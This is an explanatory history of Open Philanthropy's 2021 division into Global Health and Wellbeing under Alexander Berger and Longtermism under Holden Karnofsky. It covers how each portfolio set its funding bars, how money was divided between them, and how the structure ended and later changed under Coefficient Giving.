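# Open Philanthropy's 2021 division into Global Health and Wellbeing and Longtermism

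## What changed in June 2021 and who was in charge of what

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation that researches causes, finds projects worth funding, and recommends them to wealthy donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In mid-June 2021 (bibliographies give the 15th or the 16th), it promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive alongside Holden Karnofsky and divided its programmes between them. Berger took charge of Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW), which includes malaria prevention, medical research and farm animal welfare. Karnofsky kept Longtermism, which aims to improve the very long-run future, mainly by reducing the risk of catastrophic pandemics and of disasters from advanced AI.

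### Where the organisation came from and whose money it spends

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for organisations with good evidence behind them, most of which serve the world's poorest people. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, and Berger joined in 2011. Together they helped start GiveWell Labs, a project within GiveWell. Berger (2024) recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the project was meant to search more broadly for giving opportunities.

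The project began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, according to GiveWell (2017). Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and much of the couple's wealth was in Facebook (later Meta) stock. In 2014 the partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. They wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and Open Philanthropy said the work was becoming "extremely different" from finding evidence-backed charities for the global poor. The project legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, as Karnofsky (2017) reported in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*.

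After Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell, Tuna and Moskovitz still controlled their own fortune, and Open Philanthropy's role was to recommend grants. Berger wrote that in the earliest days, the approval process was an email to Tuna. The donors' day-to-day involvement later varied, and for long stretches staff made many decisions on their own. Both donors were founding members of the board, and in early 2018 they sat on it with Karnofsky, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell. In the 2021 change, "reporting to the board" meant reporting to a body that included the donors.

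### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy's two very different portfolios stem from an approach that Karnofsky described in *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016). He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The doubts between worldviews are partly about facts, partly about morality, and partly about how to reason under doubt. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

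His main example compared people with chickens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years, at about one cent each. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's must conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as highly must still conclude that they do 100 times as much good, while someone who thinks chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way must conclude that they achieve nothing. The two uses of money are roughly equal only within a narrow range of moral weights, and there is no particular reason to expect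 the correct weight to fall in that range.

A funder who wants only to maximise expected good has a case for spending all its money on its best guess, as Karnofsky conceded. Investors diversify because ruin is especially bad for them, but a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers nothing comparable.

Part of his answer was diminishing returns. He roughly estimated that ten times as much money in a field like AI risk or farm animal welfare might accomplish only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does five units of good under the best and one unit under each of the other nine. Giving one such sum to each worldview yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, more than the 5 × 2 = 10 units from putting all ten sums behind the best one.

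The arithmetic supports splitting the money only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. Karnofsky accepted that if one is better by orders of magnitude, as the hen calculation might suggest, it is better to concentrate the money. But he doubted that such calculations should be taken at face value, and he suspected that some moral outlooks share no common unit of good. He also imagined people with different values negotiating before any of them knows who will end up rich. They would probably agree that whoever does should fund some of everyone's causes, at least until returns fall off. Diversifying also had practical benefits, because staff who already know several fields can move money quickly if the organisation changes its mind, and can advise donors with different convictions. Karnofsky did not have a formula for how much each worldview should get.

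In January 2018 Open Philanthropy set out a plan to divide capital into "buckets", each with its own worldview and standards for grants. The buckets differed on how much the long-term future should count and how much animals should. This gave four combinations, but the two long-termist ones led to nearly the same grants, which left three buckets: long-termist, near-termist and human-centred, and near-termist and animal-inclusive. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for a general audience, invited readers to think of each bucket as a different person with different values. The donors kept the final say over how much each bucket would get.

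So the organisation had sorted its causes by outlook more than three years before it sorted its chief executives the same way.

### The announcement

Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger had for some time been the main leader of work on causes with verifiable impact within our lifetimes, while Karnofsky himself had focused increasingly on the long-run future. The promotion was supposed to "recognize this reality and formalize the division of labor". Berger became co-CEO. Under the new structure, both men reported directly to the board, and staff reporting lines followed the same division.

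| | Global Health and Wellbeing (Berger) | Longtermism (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Global health and development, including charities that GiveWell recommends; scientific research; farm animal welfare; criminal justice reform; others | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness; potential risks from advanced AI; increasing the number of people who work to safeguard the long-run future |
| Research | The research fellows who select new GHW causes | Cause prioritisation and "worldview investigations" related to the portfolio |
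| Weight on evidence | Greater weight on evidence, precedent and track record | Often works where evidence and track records are thin |
| Speed of feedback | Recognisable results more likely within about ten years | Some key premises may stay unclear for decades |
| Measure of success | Gain in health (for example, in years of life) or wellbeing worldwide | Rise in the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future |

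The second row shows that each chief executive oversaw research as well as grantmaking. Berger ran the team that decided which new causes GHW should enter. Karnofsky ran the inquiries into questions such as how dangerous advanced AI might be, and the case for much of his portfolio depended on the answers. Each side therefore had its own grantmakers and its own research. It also had its own funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it would make a grant. The division of money between the two sides was decided separately.

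GHW and Longtermism differed only in degree in how much they relied on evidence, since GHW also funded policy advocacy and scientific research, where most of the value can come from a few unlikely successes. The difference in feedback seems clearer. A programme officer who campaigns for cage-free eggs can count the companies that change their practice and do more of what works. Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can track intermediate steps, such as whether a field is attracting researchers, but may not learn for decades whether the underlying theory was right.

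The new structure reflected only one of the two disagreements from 2018. Work on the long-term future got its own chief executive, but work on animals did not. Berger took charge of work on both malaria and chickens, the pair Karnofsky had used in 2016 to show how badly worldviews can conflict. Having two chief executives therefore did nothing to settle that conflict.

Open Philanthropy also stopped calling Berger's side "near-termist". Staff had used that term, and "short-termist" before it, simply to contrast the work with longtermism. Karnofsky explained that "Global Health and Wellbeing" described the outcomes the work was trying to produce, while "near-termism" suggested, wrongly in his view, that the people doing it did not value future generations.

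In the 2018 plan, the older label "near-termist" covered someone who might judge grants by the good observable within about 50 years, or might count benefits to future people only up to a cap. One motive was doubt about how much it matters morally that large numbers of future people come to exist, and another was distrust of speculation about the distant future. The 2021 description of GHW kept the distrust of speculation but left out the doubt about future people. That made GHW easier to join for someone who cares a great deal about future generations but thinks nobody knows how to help them reliably.

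Berger's list changed within months. Open Philanthropy spun out its criminal justice programme as an independent organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in seed funding, as Karnofsky and Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. GHW opened programmes in South Asian air quality and global aid policy. It also planned a programme for effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good. The announcement had placed support for that community under Karnofsky, as a way of recruiting people to work on the long-run future. Now both portfolios had a stake in the movement, which is part of why the next episode harmed both.

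### Wytham Abbey

The clearest evidence of how the two chief executives treated each other's areas is Open Philanthropy's grant to help buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. The grant fell in Karnofsky's half because it was part of the effort to build up the community working on global catastrophic risks. A permanent venue for workshops, retreats and conferences was meant to be cheaper and easier than hiring private ones. The proposal arrived while the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was making huge commitments to the same community and money looked abundant.

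Berger did not object to the purchase. In March 2024 he called this a personal mistake. He said that as co-chief executive he had thought the purchase was not a major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, "so it wasn't my place to try to stop it".

That is one man's recollection of one grant, not a written rule, but it shows how Berger understood the job. He evidently believed that he could step in if the other side's grant endangered the whole organisation, and that otherwise he should leave it alone. This is a sensible way for two people to share a post without constantly reopening each other's decisions. It failed here because considering only the risk to Open Philanthropy missed the harm to others. Critics could parody the building as an "effective altruist castle", and Berger came to think that it had hurt the reputations of many people and organisations with no part in the decision.

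Berger did not think the grant's cost-effectiveness was the main problem. After FTX collapsed in late 2022, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for longtermist grants, and the Abbey would no longer have qualified. But Berger argued that a funder whose expected resources suddenly halve should find that some of its earlier grants look weak, or else it had been too timid before. Open Philanthropy had agreed in advance with Effective Ventures, the charity responsible for the building, that it would ask for a sale if the venue proved poor value, and by March 2024 it had done so.

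### How the two-headed structure ended

Open Philanthropy formally had two chief executives for a little over two years, but in practice for less. On 8 March 2023 Karnofsky began a leave of absence to explore working directly on AI safety, starting with standards that AI companies might adopt, and Berger ran the whole organisation in the meantime. Berger wrote in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Emily Oehlsen, who had joined as a research fellow in April 2021, in effect took over GHW at about the same time.

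The board made this permanent on 27 July 2023. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that Berger had become sole chief executive and Oehlsen managing director for GHW, while Karnofsky himself stayed on as Director of AI Strategy. He named no managing director for the longtermist side. Howie Lempel took that post on an interim basis in early 2024. Lempel had led Open Philanthropy's first work on catastrophic risks ten years earlier and had since run two of its major grantees.

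In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed the Longtermism portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), because it thought that AI and engineered pandemics were not only long-term dangers. Under the 2021 version, a grant was good if it raised the probability of a long-lasting, positive future. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* instead measures a grant by how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. Someone who cares only about people alive today could accept the newer wording. The 2018 plan had already said that a large enough reduction in risk could be worth funding for the current generation's sake alone.

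Karnofsky left on 29 April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he continued to work on AI risk. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited him with leading the organisation to put much more weight on catastrophic risks than it had at first. That March, Berger had reported that Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone now reflected the donors' views.

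Oehlsen's promotions then ended the separate reporting lines by putting programmes from both of the 2021 lists under one executive below Berger, although the two portfolio names remained in use. She took on oversight of biosecurity in mid-2024. In March 2025 she became President and took on AI as well, and Otis Reid succeeded her at GHW, as Berger (2025) set out in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. She kept the science and global health research programmes.

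When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its focus areas into funds that donors can support individually. Good Ventures was no longer its only significant client, as other donors had accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. The programme that recruits and trains people to work on catastrophic risks kept its team, but its work now falls under two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current account of how it divides money, lists four worldviews: global catastrophic risk, global health and wellbeing, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. In June 2021, Berger was in charge of all the areas that the last three cover.

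## How each portfolio decided which grants to fund

GHW staff estimated how much good a dollar would do and compared the estimate with a published threshold. The longtermist teams ranked grants against one another, and Open Philanthropy published no comparable threshold for those teams.

### How GHW put health and income in one unit

GHW pays for things as different as bed nets and campaigns to change American policy, so it needed a unit that covers both. In a hypothetical case on Coefficient Giving's website, an advocacy campaign that costs $1 million and saves the US government $100 million scores roughly 100x, because each dollar spent is worth $100 to the average American.

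*Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021), published five months after the split, set out the version of the framework that GHW still uses. It assumes logarithmic utility, meaning wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of income. A 1% raise is therefore worth the same to everyone, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income.

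The reference person earns $50,000 a year, roughly US GDP per head when Open Philanthropy adopted the unit. Giving that person a dollar counts as 1x. Someone who earns $500 a year gets (1/500) ÷ (1/50,000) = 100 times as much benefit from the same dollar, so giving it to them counts as 100x. Cash transfers to very poor people through the charity GiveDirectly score very roughly 100x.

For health, GHW counts disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life, so a treatment that spares someone ten years of an illness 20% as bad as death averts two of them. Open Philanthropy had valued a healthy year at $50,000, and the 2021 framework doubled this to $100,000. To get the multiplier for a health grant, divide that value by what the grant pays for each healthy year:

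- $100,000 ÷ $100 = 1,000x
- $100,000 ÷ $50 = 2,000x

A grant that raises incomes can also reach 2,000x if each dollar spent gives four people a 1% increase for a year, since 4 × 1% × $50,000 = $2,000.

The $100,000 is a judgement call, equal to two years of income at the reference level. A survey that the research firm IDinsight ran for GiveWell suggested that poor families in rural Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Estimates from other studies in poorer countries ranged from about 0.6 years of income in rural Bangladesh to about 7 in China, and GiveWell's weights implied 1.6. Favaloro and Berger chose 2 partly because a round number would reflect how arbitrary any exact choice was.

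Plant (2022) observed in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* that in practice the method weighs only two outcomes, higher incomes and added years of life. But Open Philanthropy sometimes used rough weights for harms such as a year in prison.

### The GHW bar from 1,000x to 2,000x and back

*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) described how to find the bar in theory. GHW would list every grant it could make over the next 50 years, sort the list by cost-effectiveness, and fund from the top until the money ran out. The bar would be the cost-effectiveness of the marginal grant, the last one funded. Nobody can write such a list, so Open Philanthropy used a rough model, but the same logic explains most of what happened to the bar, since extra money lowers it and extra good opportunities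 raise it.

| Date | GHW bar | Price of a healthy year at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | $500 |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | $50 |
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $100 |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $83 to $91 |
| 2023 | slightly over 2,000x | just under $50 |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $50 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100 |

The original 100x bar was the value of cash transfers, which Open Philanthropy thought it could always fall back on. Open Philanthropy raised the bar to 1,000x in 2019 because GiveWell's top charities had unfunded work at about that level.

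The 1,000x bars of 2019 and November 2021 are different standards, because Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a healthy year in between. The change was smaller than the last column suggests, partly because many GiveWell grants also raise incomes, and the value of income stayed the same. Open Philanthropy also began to follow GiveWell in counting the death of a young child from malaria as 51 lost years, rather than the 68 implied by life tables for Kenya. A programme that only saves young children therefore scored 2 × 51/68 = 1.5 times as high as before. For GiveWell's typical mix of benefits, the old bar would have been roughly 1,300x in the new units, so keeping the figure at 1,000x lowered the bar by about 20%.

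Open Philanthropy made that cut because its donors had grown richer and because it expected GiveWell's recommendations to attract about twice as much money as it had assumed in 2019. In its model, doubling the funding reduces the value of the marginal dollar by 1 − 2^−0.375, or about 23%.

The rise in July 2022 followed a fall in the stock market, and GiveWell had also found more good opportunities than expected. Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons for the much larger rise in October 2023. First, assets were down by about a third from the end of 2021. Second, Open Philanthropy was reconsidering how to divide its money, partly because it saw more good opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks, and GHW could expect less money than its staff had planned for. Third, GHW's newer programmes, such as those on air quality and aid policy, were finding better grants, so a given budget was used up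 before it reached some of the weaker grants it would previously have funded.

Good Ventures' assets then recovered by roughly 50% from the end of 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the bar still fell only slightly, from about 2,100x to about 2,000x, in part because new funds for economic growth and for reducing lead exposure had added strong opportunities.

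Seven months later the bar halved. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes this mainly to much higher expectations of future money from Good Ventures and others, and warns that those expectations rest on "extremely volatile assets". A secondary reason was that if advanced AI arrives safely and makes the world much richer, global health giving will be less needed later, which favours spending a fixed amount of money sooner.

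### How much the bar decided

GHW applied its bar to individual grants less strictly than the bar's precision suggests. Berger and Oehlsen contrasted GHW with GiveWell, which comes much closer to ranking its options in a single list and funding from the top. GHW gave each programme an annual budget and largely deferred to the specialists who ran it, although senior staff reviewed every grant. Commitments from earlier years accounted for about 75% of the internal GHW spending projected for 2024. The bar mattered most when GHW decided whether to open a new programme, and Berger and Oehlsen expected that the leadership would judge some individual grants to be below it.

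The estimates are also very rough. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that either the bar or the calculations it compared with the bar were within a factor of two of the truth. In 2025 researchers from GiveWell and Coefficient Giving assessed a sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's staff rated their own organisation's grants roughly three times as highly as GiveWell's staff did. In a similar exercise in 2022, the gap was a factor of 1.27. Much of the disagreement probably comes from policy and research grants, where someone has to guess the chance of success. Raising the bar from 1,000x to 2,000x is a smaller change than the threefold disagreement in 2025. Raising it can still be a sensible way to ration money, but the bar is weak evidence of any one grant's true value.

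### The objection about animals

On some estimates, grants for farm animals exceed the GHW bar by a factor of hundreds. Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, put one such estimate to Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal welfare programme, in Tremlett and Bollard's *AMA* (2024), an online question-and-answer session. Grilo started from an estimate that corporate campaigns improve 41 chicken-years per dollar, and divided it by five, to get 8.2, because Open Philanthropy believed its marginal grants were a fifth as cost-effective. He then valued moving a chicken raised for meat from a conventional to a reformed farm for a year at 2.1 times a year of average human experience, and multiplied by 0.87 to convert the result into healthy human years, which gave about 15 healthy years per dollar. The GHW bar at the time was $50 per healthy year, or 0.02 healthy years per dollar,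 so the campaigns would exceed it by a factor of about 750.

Most of the dispute is about the 2.1 figure. It implies that life on a conventional farm is so bad that sparing one chicken a year of that life does more good than a year of ordinary human life.

Oehlsen had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2023, when *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* put the advantage of animal grants at about 1,000 times. She wrote that Open Philanthropy's own estimate was at most ten times, which she considered well within the margin of error. Open Philanthropy gave animals less moral weight than the essay did and assumed a narrower range between the worst and best experiences. The strongest campaigns also already had funding, so the next grant would do less than the average past one.

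This answer is hard to check because Bollard said he could not share the exact figures. He said in 2024 that the programme used estimates by Luke Muehlhauser, whose research for Open Philanthropy examined which beings matter morally. Grilo replied that Muehlhauser's published ranges implied an average moral weight for chickens close to or above a human's.

The 2021 framework left out farm animals, so animal grants also never had to compete with human ones on this scale. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* confirms that the animal programme has a separate bar. Oehlsen said she was unsure whether the two bars should be aligned or whether it was better to divide money by worldview. Her position is coherent, but the usual argument for a single bar applies here too. If one programme's marginal grant does several times as much good as another's, moving money to the first does more good with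 the same budget. Oehlsen's "within one order of magnitude" is consistent with a gap of that size.

### The longtermist bar and the pause after FTX

Before November 2022, longtermist grantmakers had general guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. When FTX collapsed and its grants ended, Karnofsky paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Grantmakers could still approve urgent projects that seemed very likely to meet whatever funding standard was set next.

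The pause lasted until about the end of December. In a post of 30 January 2023, Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how Open Philanthropy had chosen a new bar:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and the exercise also covered some grants by FTX-linked funders. The test for any two grants was which one Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. Karnofsky merged the rankings, mostly deferring to the team leads.
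2. Staff worked out how much they could spend each year if the longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that this side would end up with 30% to 50% of all the funding available. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and about 5.5% exhausts it in 50.
3. They divided the ranked list into tiers and looked at what each cut-off would cost. With what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund tiers 1 to 4, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, for example when a grant took little time to investigate.

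By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have ranked in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would still be funded. He nevertheless expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

Grantmakers applied the bar by comparing a proposal with tier-4 grants they already knew. Outsiders could not do that, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the list with the announcement. One commenter with ties to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, complained that founders could find out the bar for a global health project but not for a biosecurity project. The tiers outlasted the emergency and were still in the glossary in 2025.

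### Why the two bars do not fit on one scale

Karnofsky agreed that the ideal would be to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, perhaps measured as a reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe. He had seen several attempts, but none had produced recommendations he trusted more than those from his informal methods.

Before the split, Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a rough figure for the cost of reducing existential risk in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). She estimated that work on faster responses to new pathogens could reduce this risk for roughly $200 trillion per "world saved", or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage points. She meant this as a conservative estimate of what the last longtermist dollar could achieve, and Open Philanthropy did not publish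 it as a bar for grants.

Even this figure's score on the GHW scale depends on whether people who might never exist count. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, each with 40 healthy years left. Preventing it would save 320 billion healthy years at $625 each, which scores 160x, below every GHW bar since 2019. Including a thousand future generations of 8 billion people who live for 70 years each lowers the cost to about 36 cents per healthy year and raises the score to about 280,000x.

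### Why a moving bar affects the two sides differently

Berger and Favaloro first made the argument about differences within GHW. A bed net charity's first $10 million might score 1,100x and its next $10 million 1,000x, because the extra nets would go to places with only slightly less malaria. A charity that looks for new malaria treatments might score 2,000x on its first $10 million and 500x on the next, because it runs out of scientists to hire. Raising the bar from 950x to 1,050x would rule out the second bed net grant but would not change what the research charity receives.

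In 2024 Berger extended this to the two portfolios. He argued that GHW opportunities cluster near their funding bar, while GCR opportunities are far above or far below theirs. The table below uses invented grants of $10 million each. A score of 1 means a grant is exactly at its own portfolio's bar, so scores can't be compared between the two columns.

| Invented grant | GHW score | GCR score |
|---|---|---|
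| A | 1.6 | 30 |
| B | 1.3 | 8 |
| C | 1.2 | 3 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| E | 1.05 | 0.4 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| G | 0.85 | 0.02 |

At first, GHW funds A to E for $50 million, and GCR funds A to D for $40 million. If both bars rise by 25%, GHW funds only A and B, and its spending falls to $20 million. If both bars fall by 20%, GHW funds all seven grants. GCR still funds only A to D in both cases.

The evidence for clustering is strongest for GiveWell's recommendations. They are easy to scale up, and other donors already fund the best of them, so Open Philanthropy's money goes to those nearer the bar. The evidence that GCR grants are widely spread is weaker. Karnofsky ranked about 45% of recent longtermist spending below the new bar, a large share for a portfolio whose grants supposedly sit far above it. The bar may have risen a long way, though. Berger thought the loss of FTX had cut the field's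 expected future funding by more than half, which by his usual rule of thumb more than doubles the value of a marginal grant. Without published scores for the tiers, outsiders can't tell how much of that spending fell below the bar because the bar rose so far, and how much because the grants had been close to the old one.

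## How money was divided between the two portfolios

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a fixed split of its money between the two portfolios, although Berger and Karnofsky each had their own programmes, staff and funding bar after June 2021. In their review of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger described the two portfolios without giving a percentage for either.

In a 2023 footnote to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger wrote that of the money Open Philanthropy had granted through 2022, about 70% had gone to GHW areas and about 30% to longtermist ones. He also explained that longtermist spending had been limited mostly by the size and number of good opportunities. Funding one more good longtermist project in 2021 therefore probably did not require taking money from bed nets. The term "separate budgets" is accurate in that each side chose its own grants, but misleading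 if it suggests that each had an allowance and spent all of it.

Staff also did not know what the next division would be, so the longtermist teams had to use a range of 30% to 50% when they reset their funding bar in January 2023.

### Yearly totals and GiveWell's part in them

In early 2022 Open Philanthropy planned to recommend roughly $800 million that year, about twice as much as in 2021, and roughly $1.2 billion in 2025, about three times as much.

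| Year | Total giving | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over $400 million | $300 million |
| 2022 | over $650 million | $350 million |
| 2023 | over $750 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | roughly $650 million (inferred) | $100 million |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | $100 million |
| 2026 | $2 billion or more (projected) | $1 billion |

The 2024 figure is an inference from Berger's statement in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that giving grew by over 50% in 2025 to pass $1 billion. Stock market changes had disrupted the original plan, and by early 2023 Open Philanthropy no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. It gave about 1.6 times its 2021 total in 2022 and about 2.5 times that total in 2025.

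*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That figure looks low, since Berger said in the same interview that it had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025. The GiveWell commitment and the AI programme, which expects to commit over $1 billion, would also together reach $2 billion before any money for animals, science or biosecurity.

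The 70/30 division depended heavily on funding for GiveWell's recommendations, which made up a large share of the total. Suppose the division had held exactly in 2022, with $455 million for GHW and $195 million for longtermist work. If Open Philanthropy had given GiveWell's recommendations $100 million instead of $350 million that year, GHW would have received $205 million, about half of the smaller total, even with longtermist funding unchanged. Funding for GiveWell's recommendations tripled between 2020 and 2021, and the $350 million for 2022 was cut from a tentative plan of $500 million.

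### The review that began in late 2022

At the end of 2022, staff began working out how to recommend that Tuna and Moskovitz divide their money between the two portfolios. Available assets had fallen by roughly half that year, largely because Meta's share price fell. (By March 2024 they had recovered to 25% below their level at the end of 2021.) A larger longtermist budget took little money from GHW when funds were plentiful, but after the fall the two portfolios were competing for the same money. Berger expected the fall to affect GHW more because he thought more of its grants were close to the bar for funding.

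FTX's Future Fund gave mainly to longtermist work on catastrophic risks. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. The collapse of FTX reduced Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropic money for that work by more than half.

To estimate how that loss changed the value of a grant, Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns, its default for fields without clear data. Under this assumption, if a field receives F dollars in total, the good done is k × ln(F), where k is a constant for that field. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/F, so halving F doubles it. For example, if a field's expected funding falls from $40 billion to $20 billion, the value of the next dollar rises from k/40 billion to k/20 billion.

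If returns follow a logarithmic curve, halving the money doubles the value of the next dollar. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 model for GHW, halving the money raises that value by only about 30%, which is a much weaker reason to move money. Berger offered the logarithmic curve as a default and didn't claim that anyone had measured it in AI safety or biosecurity.

The argument also matters more for a funder who has just become poorer. For example, a funder with $100 million might care equally about two fields, both with logarithmic returns. Another donor is giving $50 million to the second field, and nobody else funds the first. The best plan is to equalise the totals, so the funder gives $75 million to the first field and $25 million to the second. If the other donor then stops giving and the funder's own wealth halves, the best plan is to give $25 million to each. The funder still gives the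 second field the same amount, so the whole cut comes from the first.

Open Philanthropy's actual position was more complicated, because global health has many other donors and FTX's billions were only a forecast. Without a common scale for malaria and AI grants, the logarithmic argument could show that a dollar for catastrophic risks was worth more than it used to be, but not that it was worth more than a dollar for bed nets.

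AI's sudden prominence was the hardest change to interpret. More people were paying attention to the risks, which would usually make a cause less neglected, but Berger still saw little philanthropic money from other funders. Governments had started to legislate and set up AI safety institutes, so grants for policy work had a better chance of achieving something. Some of his colleagues had already expected AI breakthroughs and were less surprised. Berger came to expect more dramatic effects from AI, and so thought it more important to avoid bad ones.

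### What the review decided

Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years, but only if it could find enough grants above the higher bar it had set after FTX. Berger gave no new percentage for either portfolio. He estimated that the set of fundable GCR opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in about 20 months, though early evidence suggested that growth was slowing. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the GCR bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

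The review moved money within GHW as well as between the portfolios. Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, the 2020 level, but planned to maintain or increase funding for its own GHW programmes, such as global health research and animal welfare. Berger's reasons were that the in-house programmes were finding stronger, though riskier, grants and that GiveWell had succeeded in attracting other donors.

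GiveWell had expected the cut, and $300 million over three years was within the range it had projected in April 2023. But in 2021 it had expanded its research in the hope of raising $1 billion a year by 2025, and it now had more good programmes than it could fund. It thought some of the programmes that might go unfunded could save a life for roughly $7,500. At that price, the drop from $350 million to $100 million a year would mean about 33,000 fewer lives saved each year if no other donor stepped in. That figure is an upper limit on the loss from the reallocation, because part of the money had been lost in the stock market and Open Philanthropy spent some of the rest on other things it thought were better.

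Other donors replaced only part of the $250 million a year that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn. In 2022, GiveWell raised roughly $250 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. GiveWell later reported raising $415 million in 2024 from all donors. If $100 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, other donors gave about $65 million more in 2024 than in 2022.

The review also delayed some work. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run grantmaking on lead poisoning and other public health regulation, but waited because it did not know what the GHW budget would be. The work got its own budget line six months later. Berger said he regretted this and other delays in the work on lead.

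### The donors' part in the decision

The review was advisory, and the decision was up to Tuna and Moskovitz, who were becoming more involved in the organisation's work. In February 2024 Moskovitz published an essay touching on philanthropy and moral uncertainty, the problem that worldview diversification is meant to handle. Berger expected both donors to keep deferring largely to staff.

By 2026 the donors' preferences were a stated reason for moving money. When Coefficient Giving raised its GiveWell commitment in July 2026, it listed Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster as the third reason, after the expectation of more money in future and the advance of AI. Four months later, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) described the faster giving as "driven primarily by Dustin and Cari's wish to realize that vision".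 He added that Coefficient agreed with them, for largely the same reasons as in July. Employees wrote both accounts, so the accounts are better evidence of what the donors wanted than of how much staff would have sped up giving if the donors had not wanted it.

### From $100 million a year to $4.5 billion in three years

In December 2025 Coefficient committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion, of which $2 billion is for malaria programmes over the following two years and $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027. The three-year total is $4.5 billion.

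The July announcement described the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but the 2027 commitment for GiveWell's core work alone is one and a half times the size of the whole surge.

Part of the reasoning reverses the FTX argument that the next dollar becomes more valuable when a large funder disappears. A dollar given before large funders arrive is worth more than one given after. On the GHW curve from 2021, if funding for a field is going to triple next year, a dollar does about 1.5 times as much good this year as next year (3^0.375 ≈ 1.5), assuming the same range of projects in both years. Charities also need time to hire and to expand into new regions before they can use very large sums.

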